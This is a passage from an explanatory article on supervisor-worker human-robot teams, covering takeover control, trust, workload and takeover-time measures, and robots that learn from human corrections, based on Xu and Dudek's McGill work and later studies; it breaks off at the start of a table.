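# Supervisor-worker human-robot teams: delegation, takeover control and trust

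## What is a supervisor-worker team, and how does a takeover work?

A supervisor-worker team consists of a person and an autonomous robot that share a task. The robot does the work by default, while the person watches and can take control at any moment. For example, a driver may let a car steer itself along a motorway and grab the wheel when the car drifts, or a drone operator may let the aircraft follow a river and nudge it back when it loses track of the bank. A takeover is the period in which the person steers, though many papers call it an intervention. Delegation means leaving all or part of the task to the robot.

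*A Review on Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (Rezaei Khavas, 2021) describes supervisory collaboration as a common class of human-robot teamwork. The most detailed work on it came from Anqi Xu and Gregory Dudek at McGill University in Montreal. From 2012 to 2016, they focused on whether a robot could detect that its supervisor was losing trust in it and change its behaviour in response. Xu's doctoral thesis, *Efficient Collaboration with Trust-Seeking Robots* (2016), which Dudek supervised, defines the structure of these teams precisely enough for each part to be examined separately.

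### The control loop

A sensor, usually a camera, captures an image of the world. The agent, the software that perceives, plans and decides, turns that image into a low-level command such as a turn rate. It sends the command to the actuator, which consists of the motors and the manufacturer's controllers for them. The vehicle then moves, and the sensor captures an image of the new view.

Meanwhile the person watches the vehicle or its camera feed. When the person pushes a joystick, it sends commands of the same kind as the agent's, such as turn rates. Both sets of commands go to a command multiplexer, a switch that passes one input to the actuator and blocks the other. It passes the person's command if there is one, and the agent's otherwise.

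Xu writes the agent as a function *A*:

(y_r, s) ← A(x, θ, s)

Here x is the sensor data, θ the agent's adjustable settings, s its internal memory and y_r the command it produces. Let y_h stand for the human's command, and ∅ for no command at all. The actuator then receives

u = y_h if y_h ≠ ∅, and u = y_r if y_h = ∅.

That is the whole rule. It contains no negotiation and no test of whether the human's command is a good one.

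In the McGill simulator studies, the supervisor held a gamepad and at first took over by holding down a shoulder button and tilting a stick. In a later study Xu dropped the button, so that pushing the stick began a takeover and letting go ended it. This made takeovers very easy to start, which matters when a count of takeovers is used as evidence of the supervisor's state of mind. The agent kept processing images while the person steered. The screen showed a blue arrow for the direction the agent would have chosen beside a green arrow for the person's choice, so the supervisor could see whether the agent was ready to take back control. People who walked beside a wheeled robot without a screen could only find out by letting go of the controls.

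### Following a coastline

All the robots in the thesis follow the edge of something visible, such as a coastline, road, footpath or kerb. In most of the experiments, the vehicle moves forward at a fixed speed, so only its steering needs to be controlled.

The software first sorts the pixels of each image into two groups, target and background, by colour or brightness. It smooths away stray specks, finds the line where the two regions meet, and converts the position of that line into a steering command. For a robot with a forward-facing camera, Xu used the formula

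y_r = M₁χ + M₂φ + M₃

where χ is the point at which the line crosses the bottom of the image and φ is the line's slope. The three M values set how sharply the robot turns and how far from the kerb it stays. They belong to the settings θ, along with choices such as whether to sort pixels by hue or by greyscale, and whether to look for a single edge (a coast) or a strip with two sides (a road). Good values for a straight highway can be poor ones for a ragged shoreline, and somebody has to choose them.

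The task dates from a field trial on Barbados that preceded the work on trust. Xu's team flew a small fixed-wing drone three times along a kilometre of shore, extracted nearly 6,000 video frames, and had five volunteers mark the coastline in every one. On these recordings, the better of the software's two configurations had a mean steering error below 15 degrees, about 1.3 times the disagreement among the volunteers. On a fourth flight, the software steered the drone live, at 14 metres per second in a crosswind. It followed the shore well until near the end, when it classified a large shallow reef as land. The drone headed out to sea, and the team had to disengage the software and order the aircraft home.

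Xu later concluded that briefly steering the robot back toward land by hand might have fixed the problem, but the system couldn't accept manual steering. That limitation led to the supervisor-worker design. In the recordings, however, the volunteers also disagreed most over shallow reef, where the water blurs into the shore. This means a takeover doesn't guarantee the right course, because people would not have agreed on the heading in at least some of the places where this robot most needed correcting.

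The same boundary follower later ran on a simulated drone flying over satellite imagery, on a four-wheeled Husky robot on the McGill campus, and on the SL-Commander, an electric all-terrain vehicle that the Canadian Space Agency uses for planetary research.

### Six assumptions

Xu lists six conditions that define the team:

1. The human and the robot work toward a single, shared set of goals.
2. The agent is separate from the actuator, and only movement commands pass between them.
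3. The agent has settings that software can change while the robot is running.
4. The actuator carries out every human command, overriding the agent.
5. The robot accepts the human's commands and feedback without questioning whether they are legitimate or safe.
6. The supervisor pays continuous attention to the robot and its progress.

The second and third are up to the designer. The others depend on people and circumstances, and attention is the least reliable. Xu encouraged it with incentives that people supervising robots in everyday work don't have. Participants in the simulator sessions were scored on the ground they covered. In one study, they earned points at a tenth of the normal rate during takeovers, received a fixed penalty whenever the drone strayed so far that the session had to restart, and could post their totals on a public leaderboard.

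An untouched joystick means that the robot's behaviour is acceptable if the supervisor is watching, but it means very little if the supervisor may be looking elsewhere. Later researchers have included this distraction in their models. *Assistance-Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy* (2024) covers a person who oversees a mobile robot arm while tracking a target in a second task. It treats the decision to interrupt the arm as depending on both trust and how absorbed the person is in the tracking.

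Human authority also looks more complicated outside the simulator. When the SL-Commander drove itself, its steering wheel and throttle pedal did not respond to human input. The participant sat in the passenger seat and steered by gamepad, while a second person in the driver's seat controlled the brake and the emergency stop. On campus, a member of the research team walked along with another gamepad that could override both the Husky's software and the participant. In both field trials, then, someone else could overrule the supervisor. This was sensible given the fifth assumption, because a robot that always obeys will also carry out mistaken commands. The supervisor also loses authority if the radio link fails, and the Barbados drone was close to the limit of its operating range when it reached the reef.

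The shared goal is more stable, but it can lapse briefly. Xu lists a change of objective as one reason for a takeover. In that case, the supervisor steers toward a different road to show the robot what to follow next. Until the robot switches to the new road, the two are pursuing different targets, and the joystick signal alone does not show whether the supervisor is correcting an error or changing the plan.

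### Between remote control and full autonomy

Teleoperation is at one end of the range. Sheridan (1989) defines it as extending a person's senses and hands by linking them to artificial sensors and actuators at a distance. In its simplest form, the person steers continuously, and the work stops if the person stops. At the other end, the robot acts alone. Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, did much to describe the levels in between. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) examined remotely controlled submersibles at different degrees of automation. Xu summarises its scale of levels of autonomy as running from a computer that recommends actions for the operator to carry out, through one that acts and informs the operator, to one that acts and ignores the operator.

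Sheridan calls much of the middle ground supervisory control. In *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, Sheridan and Hennessy (1984) reported on a workshop of nine specialists on how to study it. They defined it as one or more people setting the starting conditions for a computer, monitoring it and adjusting it intermittently, while the computer closes the control loop by sensing, acting, and sensing the result without waiting for a person. They compared the computer to "a knowledgeable human staff member" standing between the operator and the process. A supervisor-worker team is one narrow case of this definition, which covers power stations and airliners as well as robots.

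A level of automation doesn't specify who decides when control changes hands. In *Adaptive Automation, Level of Automation, Allocation Authority, Supervisory Control, and Adaptive Control*, Sheridan (2011) separates the level of automation from the authority to allocate control. Xu's teams are human-gated, meaning that the person always has this authority. In a robot-gated system, the robot decides when to hand over control. Some systems combine the two, such as the one in *When To Seek Help* (2024), where the supervisor steps in when the robot seems about to fail, as in Xu's design, but also helps when the robot asks.

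Supervisory control also doesn't specify what kind of command the person gives. Someone overseeing a drone could name a region to survey and leave the route to the machine, set a series of GPS waypoints, or take the stick and fly. Only the last of these is a takeover in Xu's sense. People already know how to steer, and steering produces the continuous signal that a robot needs to estimate its supervisor's trust from moment to moment. A supervisor who sets a waypoint every ten minutes gives the robot one piece of evidence in that time, whereas one who steers gives it many per second. Xu concedes that systems that let people move between goals, waypoints and steering as the situation demands are richer.

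The multiplexer also embodies a choice between switching and blending. Under switching, one party has full control at any instant. Under blending, the vehicle receives a mixture, in the simplest case

u = α·y_h + (1 − α)·y_r

with α somewhere between 0 and 1. Anca Dragan and Siddhartha Srinivasa developed a general account of such mixtures for robot arms, in which the robot estimates what the person is trying to do and helps them do it. Blending can make a clumsy input precise. It can also go wrong in a way that switching cannot: if the person steers left around a tree and the software steers right, the average of the two commands leads into the tree. For research on takeovers, switching has a further attraction, since the log records exactly who was steering in every frame. The share of time under manual control then becomes a simple count, and researchers can use it as one measure of the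 person's workload.

### Trust, reliance and delegation

Rezaei Khavas reports that many studies of robots borrow their definition of trust from John Lee and Katrina See, who wrote about automation generally. They define trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Xu defines trust more narrowly, as the belief that another party is competent and reliable. This leaves out honesty and good intentions, so it doesn't cover a passenger's concern about whether a self-driving car would put the passenger's own safety first. Xu's reasons are that competence is easier to model mathematically and that a robot that shares its supervisor's goals has little use for deception. Participants in the studies were told outright that the robots were programmed only to do the task.

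Even in this narrow sense, "trust" covers two things. One is the degree of trust, which Xu represents as a number from 0 (complete distrust) to 1 (absolute trust). This trust is always for some purpose, so someone who trusts a robot to vacuum the floor may not trust it to answer the door. The other is the decision to rely on the robot, such as by delegating a task to it. Other writers call this reliance.

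How much a supervisor trusts a robot doesn't always match whether they let it work on its own. They may think highly of it and steer anyway because they enjoy steering, or think poorly of it and leave it running because they are distracted. This makes trust hard to measure, because researchers can observe only people's answers and actions. According to Rezaei Khavas, some studies count how often people intervene and others look at whether people assign the next job to the robot, and anyone who uses such a measure has to show that the behaviour reflects the attitude. Trust is calibrated when it matches what the robot can do. Overtrust is more trust than the robot's reliability warrants, and it leads people to accept bad results without checking them. Undertrust is less trust than the robot's reliability warrants, and it leads people to leave a capable robot unused.

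In the McGill proposal, trust links the robot's performance to the person's workload. When the robot performs well, the supervisor trusts it more, delegates more and takes over less often. When it performs badly, trust falls and the supervisor spends more time steering. Xu compares this to an office where a lead engineer who distrusts an assistant double-checks the work or does it alone, and a conscientious assistant notices the tasks drying up and tries to do better. A robot could likewise treat takeovers as signs of lost trust and adjust its behaviour until the supervisor relies on it again. In *Towards Efficient Collaborations with Trust-Seeking Adaptive Robots*, Xu and Dudek therefore treat improving the robot's performance, reducing the human's workload and building trust as a single problem. They wanted the robot to seek greater trust, but not everyone in the field shares that goal.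 In *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming*, Webb and Hunt (2026) advocate moving from repairing trust to "trust satisficing", which means settling for enough trust.

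## How is team efficiency measured, and what does a takeover cost?

Whether a robot should seek more trust or settle for enough depends partly on how much the extra trust helps the team. Xu judges this benefit by team efficiency, which covers how well the task goes, how hard the person works and how satisfied they are, so it takes more than one measurement to capture.

### The measures

In one McGill simulator study, 15 people from the university's robotics lab supervised a drone as it followed a highway, a forest path and a coastline. Each person flew four three-minute sessions, one entirely by hand and the others with different versions of the steering software. Xu scored every session on coverage, tracking error, agent failure rate, takeover share and user preference.

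Coverage is the amount of the course that passes under the drone's camera before time runs out. If the course is fixed and there is no time limit, completion time measures progress instead. Neither measures how precisely the drone flies, since a drone that weaves from side to side can still keep the road in view. Tracking error, the mean distance between the drone's path and the true boundary, does measure this weaving.

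The agent failure rate is the fraction of camera frames that the software rejects because it can't find a usable boundary. It counts only the failures that the software detects, so it may leave out frames in which the robot follows the wrong line, as the Barbados drone did at the reef.

Xu measured workload by takeover share, the fraction of frames under manual control. Users rated their preference on a five-point scale after each session.

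Other researchers measure workload more directly. The most common questionnaire is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), on which people rate how demanding a task was, often on a 21-point scale. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) notes that such ratings often disagree with physiological and behavioural measures.

Giving the person a second task measures spare attention without relying on self-report. In the standard version for drivers, a light, sound or vibration appears every three to five seconds and the person responds as fast as possible. Slow or missed responses suggest that the main task leaves little attention to spare. They can also mean that the main task demands too little, because bored people respond slowly too, and Vasta and Biondi advise against using the test alone.

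The design that looks best can depend on the measure. *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human-machine system performance* (2014) compared manual control of a targeting task with partial automation, where the pilot kept the final decision to release a weapon, and with full automation. Tracking error was highest under manual control. On a monitoring task, however, people responded faster under partial automation than under full automation.

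### Combining the measures by rank

A weighted sum is the obvious way to get one number, but somebody has to choose the weights. Xu thought this would take extensive experiments, and the participants seemed to disagree about the weights. Some took over constantly to keep the drone exactly above the boundary, while others tolerated small deviations as long as the boundary stayed in view.

Research on cars has the same difficulty. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviewed 100 articles and found 38 indicators of how well a takeover went, none of which is an accepted criterion. Some researchers treat a wide margin before a collision as a sign of a good takeover. Others object that drivers often achieve it by braking hard, which is unpleasant.

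Xu's solution was to rank the four configurations on each measure and average the ranks. The Friedman test then checks whether the average ranks differ by more than chance would produce. With N sets of rankings, k configurations and R_j as the average rank of configuration j, its statistic is

χ² = [12N / k(k + 1)] · [ΣR_j² − k(k + 1)²/4]

This is zero when every configuration has the same average rank, and it grows as they spread out. A large value shows that some difference exists without showing where. For that Xu used the Nemenyi test, which treats two configurations as different only if their average ranks are further apart than

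q · √(k(k + 1) / 6N)

Here q is a constant that depends on k and the chosen significance level. For four configurations and 15 sets of rankings, the gap must exceed about 1.2 ranks at the usual 5% level, out of a maximum possible gap of 3.

As a check, Xu applied Kemeny-Young voting. This method scores every possible order of the configurations (24 orders for four configurations) and selects the one that agrees with the most pairwise preferences. It produces an order even when the preferences run in a circle, with A above B, B above C and C above A. In the simulator study, it produced the same order as the average ranks.

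Ranks don't show the size of a difference. Suppose robot A covers 81% of a course with a takeover share of 50%, and robot B covers 80% with a takeover share of 5%. Each robot ranks first on one measure and second on the other, so they tie, even though almost any supervisor would choose B.

Ranking doesn't really avoid the choice of weights either. Xu's average counts its five measures equally, but three of them describe how well the task went, so task performance counts three times as much as workload or preference, which have one measure each. Manual flight also has a takeover share of 100% by definition, so it ranks last on that measure however well the person flies.

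In the simulator study, the Friedman test found a significant difference over the whole session, but the Nemenyi test found none between any two of the three software versions. Xu concluded that the versions were about equally efficient. Failing to find a difference doesn't establish that, particularly when the test uses ranks.

### The effort of watching

A more basic flaw in using takeover share to measure workload is that a supervisor who watches intently for an hour without touching the joystick scores zero.

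Takeover share can badly understate the human's workload, as partially automated cars show. The car steers and controls its speed while the driver must keep watching, so the takeover share is zero for long stretches. Vasta and Biondi pooled 41 studies with 1,482 participants that compared this arrangement with ordinary driving. The difference in mental workload was 0.04 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.08 to 0.15), so supervising the car was about as much mental work as driving it. They found signs that studies with null results had gone unpublished, which if anything strengthens the conclusion.

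One exception was studies that gave people another task to do in both conditions. In these, people rated their workload clearly lower with the automation on, by 0.58 standard deviations. Without another task, there was no reliable difference. Delegating to robots may therefore reduce workload mainly when people have something else to do, and the participants in the McGill sessions did not.

Drivers also looked away from the road more with the automation on, by about half a standard deviation, and there was no sign of publication bias for this result. This undercuts Xu's assumption that the supervisor pays continuous attention. *Multimodal interface and reliability displays* (2023) notes that people find it hard to keep watching a display where little happens, and that their thoughts wander when monitoring is easy and monotonous.

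Psychologists call this decline in alertness over time a loss of vigilance. Evidence from driving studies is mixed on when it occurs. In three of the studies that Vasta and Biondi reviewed, responses on the second task slowed more quickly over time with automation than without, but other studies suggested the opposite. In one experiment, NASA-TLX scores differed between automated and manual driving after 50 minutes but not after 10 or 30. A three-minute session with a scoreboard can't show whether a supervisor would still be watching closely at the end of a shift.

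### Takeover time

The joystick log records only the steering, which is one part of a takeover. Before steering, the supervisor has to notice the problem, work out what the robot is doing, decide on a correction and reach for the controls. Afterward, they have to judge whether the robot is ready to resume, let go of the controls, and find their place again in whatever else they were doing.

Research on automated driving has measured the early steps of a takeover in most detail. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, pooled 129 studies with 4,556 participants. They defined takeover time as the time from an alert, or a road event that requires action, to the driver's first braking, steering or button press. The average across 520 experimental conditions was 2.72 seconds, and the averages for individual conditions ranged from 0.69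 to 19.79 seconds.

Much of this spread reflects how much time people had. The slowest average came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown, so they had little reason to hurry. Takeovers averaged 2.25 seconds in urgent situations and 3.95 seconds in low-urgency ones. People therefore partly choose how long they take, so a measured takeover time doesn't show how fast they could have been.

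By comparing conditions within the same experiment, Zhang and colleagues could estimate the effect of single factors:

| Change in conditions | Average effect on takeover time |
|---|---|
| Holding a device such as a phone | 1.33 s slower |
| Doing a visual task hands-free | 0.29 s slower |
| Taking over for the second time | 1.00 s faster |
| Getting an alert, compared with none | 0.58 s faster |
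| Alert by sound, compared with a visual alert only | 1.41 s faster |

The last figure comes from five or fewer studies. The effect of practice matters for robot experiments because a supervisor who takes over every few seconds is much better rehearsed than one who takes over twice a month.

These times don't fully transfer to robots. Only 34 of the 520 conditions lacked an alert, whereas a robot supervisor often has to notice the error unaided (though the first McGill simulator did warn people when the drone strayed off course). Only five of the 129 studies used real cars. Liang and colleagues compare the pooled average with the 1.14-second average for 1,143 takeovers reported by four vehicle manufacturers, and they caution against applying simulator results directly.

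Average takeover times also hide the slow responders who are most likely to crash. In a later talk, *Transition from automated to manual driving*, Martens and Zhang (2020) pointed out that individual drivers could take much longer than average, and that their analysis covered the speed of takeovers but not their quality.

A driver who has begun to steer still needs time to finish the manoeuvre. Liang and colleagues took ten studies that recommended how much warning a car should give and subtracted the takeover time in each. Takeover time averaged 2.65 seconds, and the recommended warning left another 6.00 seconds. The calculation is rough because the ten studies used different standards for success, but it suggests that takeover time accounts for less than a third of the warning a driver should get.

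### Out of the loop

Someone who has stopped steering, and perhaps stopped watching, has to reassess the situation before correcting anything. Researchers call this the out-of-the-loop problem. *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance* (2026) attributes it to the shift from actively controlling the machine to passively supervising it, which makes it harder for people to predict what the machine will do and to process new information.

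Endsley (2024) has studied the problem since the 1990s. In an early experiment, Endsley and a colleague automated a navigation task with an expert system and then made the system fail. Poor awareness of the situation was associated with slower decisions after the failure. The amount of control people had kept beforehand affected how much awareness they lost.

In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defend the claim that a higher degree of automation (DOA) improves performance and reduces workload while the automation works, but makes things worse when it fails. They call this the lumberjack effect because a taller tree falls further.

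Three of these researchers had earlier pooled 18 experiments. For each experiment, they ranked the conditions from least to most automated, ranked them again by how well people did, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A value of 1 means that the rankings match, and −1 means that they are reversed. The average correlation was 0.51 for routine performance, −0.34 for performance after the automation broke down (from nine experiments), and −0.29 for awareness of the situation.

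These figures have the same weakness as the McGill rankings. They show that the harm tends to grow with automation, but not whether it amounts to half a second or half a minute. The pattern was strongest where automation went from interpreting information to choosing the action, with a correlation of −0.90 for performance after a breakdown, although at most six experiments contributed to it. This result bears directly on supervisor-worker teams because a robot that steers itself is already choosing its actions.

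Jamieson and Skraaning dispute this claim. They looked for the trade-off in data on nuclear plant operators who used a computerised procedure system, and did not find it. Wickens and colleagues replied that the study was not designed to test the effect, and Endsley also rejects the criticism. Jamieson and Skraaning's deeper objection is that complex systems behave in ways that experiments on simpler tasks can't predict. That seems a fair warning about control rooms, but it applies less to one person watching one robot follow a kerb, which is much closer to the laboratory tasks.

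Newer evidence mostly supports the original finding. In *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2025), people managed simulated air traffic with either more or less automated help in detecting conflicts between aircraft. When the automation missed a conflict, the people with less help resolved it faster.

Independent replications are scarce, however. *The Prevalence of Replication Studies in Human Factors (2020-2024)* (2025) examined the journal that published much of this work. About 9% of the studies tried to replicate an earlier result, and roughly three-quarters of those attempts shared at least one author with the original study.

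If the effect holds for robots, making a robot more reliable reduces the number of takeovers but makes each one harder. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* describes the extreme case as the automation conundrum, in which the more reliable a system is, the less likely its supervisor is to notice a problem and intervene effectively. A falling takeover share could mean that the robot has improved or that the supervisor has stopped noticing its mistakes. Tracking error can help tell the two apart.

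### When is a takeover worth it?

An invented example shows how these costs affect the decision. Suppose that an uncorrected error costs 60 seconds of rework. A takeover costs 5 seconds of steering plus 7 seconds of re-engagement, meaning the time the person needs to get back into the robot's situation beforehand and into other work afterwards. If p is the chance that the robot is about to make the error, and a takeover always prevents it, taking over saves time when

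60p > 5 + 7, so p > 12/60 = 20%

Below 20%, the supervisor does better to leave the robot alone and accept an occasional error. The threshold rises as re-engagement gets slower:

| Re-engagement | Total cost of a takeover | Take over when the chance of error exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 2 s | 7 s | 12% |
| 7 s | 12 s | 20% |
| 15 s | 20 s | 33% |
| 25 s | 30 s | 50% |
| 55 s | 60 s | never |

A supervisor absorbed in other work should accept more risk from the same robot than one who is already watching it. An observer who saw only the joystick inputs might conclude that the busy supervisor trusted the robot more.

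The threshold also depends on the supervisor's skill. If takeovers prevent the error only four times in five, the expected saving falls from 60p to 48p and the threshold rises to 25%. The calculation also gives the person's time and the robot's time equal weight, which raises the weighting problem again. If a second of the person's time is worth two of the robot's, and the rework takes up only the robot's time, the threshold doubles to 40%.

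The formula leaves out the effort of watching because the supervisor makes that effort whether or not they take over. That effort matters earlier, when deciding whether to use a supervised robot at all. Even if a robot needs only one 12-second takeover an hour, the supervisor still has to watch it for the whole hour.

Some experiments attach an explicit penalty to takeovers. In *Impact of Cognitive Load on Human Trust in Hybrid Human-Robot Collaboration*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) had 54 people build a ten-block pyramid with a robot arm. Before each of the robot's moves, the participant could let it proceed or override it and give up the reward for that step. If the pyramid collapsed, the task ended and the participant lost everything they had earned in it.

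Under these rules, the threshold for overriding falls as the pyramid grows. For simplicity, we assume that every block earns one yuan, that the participant never topples the pyramid, and that later rewards don't count. Someone who has earned G yuan can keep G by overriding, or let the robot try for G + 1 with a chance p of losing everything. Overriding is better when p exceeds 1/(G + 1). This threshold is 50% with one yuan at stake and 10% with nine, so a careful participant would override the same robot more readily near the end.

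## Can takeovers teach the robot, so that fewer are needed?

A takeover saves more time if the robot learns from it. In the invented example above, a 12-second takeover saved time only when the chance of a 60-second error exceeded 20%. If each takeover also makes the robot less likely to repeat the mistake, saving an average of 6 seconds of later takeovers, the threshold falls to 10%.

Xu built a robot that learned from takeovers before studying trust directly. With this approach, called Adaptation from Participation, the supervisor only has to steer when the robot needs it. The software treats that steering as an example and adjusts its settings to match, so the supervisor doesn't have to change them through a menu while watching a moving vehicle.

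### Searching for better settings

As before, the agent is a function A whose commands depend on the camera image x, its settings θ and its memory s. Xu supposes that at every moment at least one choice of settings, θ*, would make the robot behave as the supervisor wants. θ* shifts when the light, the terrain or the supervisor's aim changes. The robot can't observe θ* and has only the supervisor's commands, y_h. Xu therefore assumes that the supervisor, besides paying constant attention, takes over whenever the robot behaves badly and steers in a way that fixes the problem. If so, the robot's settings must be close enough to θ* by the time the supervisor lets go.

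During a takeover, Xu's algorithm, Adaptive Parameter Exploration (APEX), looks for settings under which the robot would have issued the same commands as the person. It scores each candidate θᵢ by its average squared mismatch over the last W camera frames:

cost(θᵢ) = (1/W) Σ ‖y_h − A(x, θᵢ, s)‖²

Suppose the person commanded turn rates of 0.6 and 0.8 in two frames, and a candidate would have produced 0.5 both times. Its mean squared error is (0.01 + 0.09)/2 = 0.05, compared with zero for a perfect match.

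APEX refines several candidates, called particles, in parallel while it waits for the next frame. In the simulated drone's software, two kinds of boundary and three ways of sorting pixels gave six combinations of discrete settings. Each combination had its own particle, which adjusted the continuous settings, such as how sharply to steer, in small steps that reduced the cost. Two more particles kept restarting from random values, in case the others had settled on a poor solution. A final particle kept the previous best settings, so that an update would never be worse than them.

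This version is a "black box" method because it only requires running the steering software and observing the output. If the steering formula can be inverted, a "white box" version calculates the best continuous settings directly.

Picking whichever particle matched the latest frames best would make the robot switch back and forth between candidates. APEX instead keeps a running total for each particle and picks the lowest:

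Cᵢ ← γCᵢ + cost(θᵢ)

The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the past counts. At γ = 0.4, a cost from three updates ago has 6% of the weight of the newest one. At γ = 0.7, it has 34%. APEX then copies the winner's discrete settings outright, but moves the continuous ones only part of the way:

θ ← θ + α(θ_winner − θ)

The learning rate α sets the size of that step. If the winner stays the same, α = 0.4 closes 90% of the gap within five updates, while α = 0.2 takes eleven. Xu used α = 0.4 and γ = 0.4 for the fast-moving drone, and α = 0.2 and γ = 0.7 for the slower wheeled robot. When the supervisor lets go, the search stops and the totals return to zero.

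APEX can only tune software that already works reasonably well, because it can't produce a behaviour that no setting allows. It also has no long-term memory, so settings learned on a coastline overwrite those that suited the highway. This is sensible if the supervisor's wishes keep changing, but they may have to repeat the same lesson.

### The McGill trials

Xu compared APEX with the same steering software at fixed, hand-tuned settings, and with fully manual control.

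In the 15-person simulator study, white-box APEX ranked first over the whole session, followed by the hand-tuned version, black-box APEX and manual control. Only manual control ranked significantly lower than the others.

The hand-tuned version ranked first on the highway and the forest path, but not significantly ahead of white-box APEX. On the ragged coastline, both APEX versions ranked above the hand-tuned one, which kept losing the shore despite repeated corrections. This is the study's strongest evidence for adaptation, though that difference was not significant in the pairwise test either. Still, the study suggests that ordinary steering corrections can replace a good deal of expert tuning.

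Seven of the same people later walked beside the Husky robot on campus and had to keep it 1.5 feet from a footpath, then 1 foot from a grass edge, then half a foot from a kerb. Black-box APEX ranked first overall and on every segment. It finished faster and steered more accurately than the hand-tuned version in every trial. However, the course gave it an advantage, because the required distance kept changing while the hand-tuned version used one set of values throughout.

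The Friedman test gave p < 0.05 for the whole course and for the kerb, p = 0.08 for the grass edge and p = 0.28 for the footpath. (Xu's written summary places the differences on the footpath and grass edge, which doesn't fit these figures.) Even at a looser 10% level, the Nemenyi test didn't clearly separate the three.

Finally, four roboticists rode in the SL-Commander around a one-kilometre gravel loop. They started at speeds as low as 2 km/h and soon sped up, reaching as much as 20 km/h. All four finished without help from the safety driver. When one passenger steered off the gravel onto fresh wheel tracks in a muddy field, the vehicle learned to follow the tracks after brief manual steering.

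The takeover share in the vehicle was 40%, higher than in the simulator or on campus. Passengers said they were worried about their safety, and some took over before a stretch beside a water-filled ditch even though the vehicle had been following the road well. The vehicle averaged 9.35 km/h under its own control and 8.76 km/h during takeovers. Xu treats the faster autonomous speed as a sign of confidence, but passengers may have taken over in places where anyone would slow down. The trial tested only one configuration, so it can't show whether learning reduced takeovers.

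### From settings to skills

Most recent systems use a neural network, called a policy, that turns camera images directly into movements, so corrections can change the robot's whole behaviour instead of just a few settings.

The simplest way to train a policy is to have it imitate human demonstrations. But a small error can put the robot in a situation that the demonstrations never covered, where it makes a larger error. DAgger, published by Stéphane Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Drew Bagnell in 2011, addresses this by letting the robot act, having an expert give the right action for each situation it reaches, and retraining on everything collected so far. In theory, errors then grow in proportion to the length of the task instead of its square. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) notes that this result depends on several assumptions and guarantees nothing for a finite amount of data.

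Labelling every situation takes a lot of work. In HG-DAgger, the human-gated version, the expert provides examples only by taking over when the robot struggles. This works as in Xu's teams, except that the robot keeps the corrections permanently. In robot-gated methods such as *Reward-DAgger* (2026), the robot requests the takeover.

Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues (2022), in *Robot Learning on the Job*, also made use of when takeovers happened. Their system, Sirius, divides its recordings into demonstrations, corrections, ordinary robot actions, and the robot's last 15 actions before each correction. Those 15 actions take about two seconds, which was their operator's average reaction time, so they treated them as mistakes. Each example then has the weight

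w = P*/P

where P is its category's share of the recordings and P* is the share that the designers want in training. They set P* to 50% for corrections and zero for the actions just before them. Demonstrations keep their original share, and ordinary robot actions make up the rest. For example, if the recordings are 10% corrections, 5% actions before corrections, 20% demonstrations and 65% ordinary actions, each correction counts five times and each ordinary action about 0.46 times.

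Over three rounds of work and retraining on four tasks, such as fitting gears onto shafts, the robot succeeded more often by itself and the takeover share fell. On real hardware, its success rate was 27% higher than the best earlier method's. In simulation, the system performed just as well with 15–30% of the data when it discarded the runs with the fewest takeovers, which suggests that the corrected runs held most of the useful information. However, only one operator supervised each task, so part of the fall in takeovers may have occurred because that person grew more tolerant.

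A robot that only imitates corrections can't do much better than the person who made them. Reinforcement learning can, because the robot tries actions, receives a reward when the task succeeds, and learns which actions lead there. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, combined this with takeovers in a system called HIL-SERL. (This Xu is Charles Xu of the University of California, Berkeley.)

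An operator first gives 20 to 30 demonstrations and trains a classifier to recognise success from camera images. The robot then practises while the operator corrects it with a 3D mouse. The system stores demonstrations in one pool and the robot's attempts in another, puts corrections in both, and draws equally from the two pools for training. It estimates Q(s, a), the future reward expected from action a in situation s, and shifts the policy toward actions with high estimates, so a clumsy correction loses its influence once the robot finds a better action.

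Most tasks took between 1 and 2.5 hours of training, though fitting a timing belt took six. The robot then succeeded in every test, with 100 trials for most tasks. A failure rate of up to about 3% could still produce a perfect score over 100 trials. Imitation methods, mostly HG-DAgger with the same number of attempts and comparable corrections, averaged 49.7% success. HIL-SERL's takeover share fell to zero during training, while HG-DAgger's did not decline consistently.

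Luo and colleagues also trained the robot with 200 demonstrations instead of corrections. It then inserted a memory card in 48% of trials and never assembled a car dashboard, whereas with corrections it succeeded in 100% of trials on both tasks. It learned to flip an object in a pan perfectly well without corrections.

Physical Intelligence has applied corrections to a much larger vision-language-action model, a network that turns camera images and written instructions into movements. Physical Intelligence's *π∗0.6* (2025) compares the method to learning to assemble boxes from a teacher, who demonstrates and then corrects your mistakes before you practise alone. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2026) explain in *π∗0.6* that a second network predicts how long the robot still needs to finish the task. Actions that improve on this prediction by enough get the label "positive", and the rest get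 "negative". The model trains on both kinds of action, with the label as part of its input, and always receives "positive" when controlling the robot at work.

For box assembly, Amin and colleagues collected 600 unassisted attempts and 360 supervised attempts with corrections in each of two rounds. The number of boxes completed per hour dropped after the first round and doubled in the second. The final robot folded and labelled boxes with about 90% success within a ten-minute limit. It's hard to tell how much the corrections contributed, because the robot also practised alone. In a T-shirt folding experiment without corrections, two rounds of 300 attempts raised output by 50%. Amin and colleagues report that the value of corrections depends on the task, and that combining them with unassisted attempts generally works best.

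### What can a takeover mean?

Besides correcting an error or changing the goal, a supervisor may take over because the robot did something acceptable that they would have done differently, or just out of caution, like the passengers beside the ditch. The joystick log doesn't record the reason, so each method makes its own assumption:

| Method | Robot's actions just before the takeover | Supervisor's actions |
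|---|---|---|
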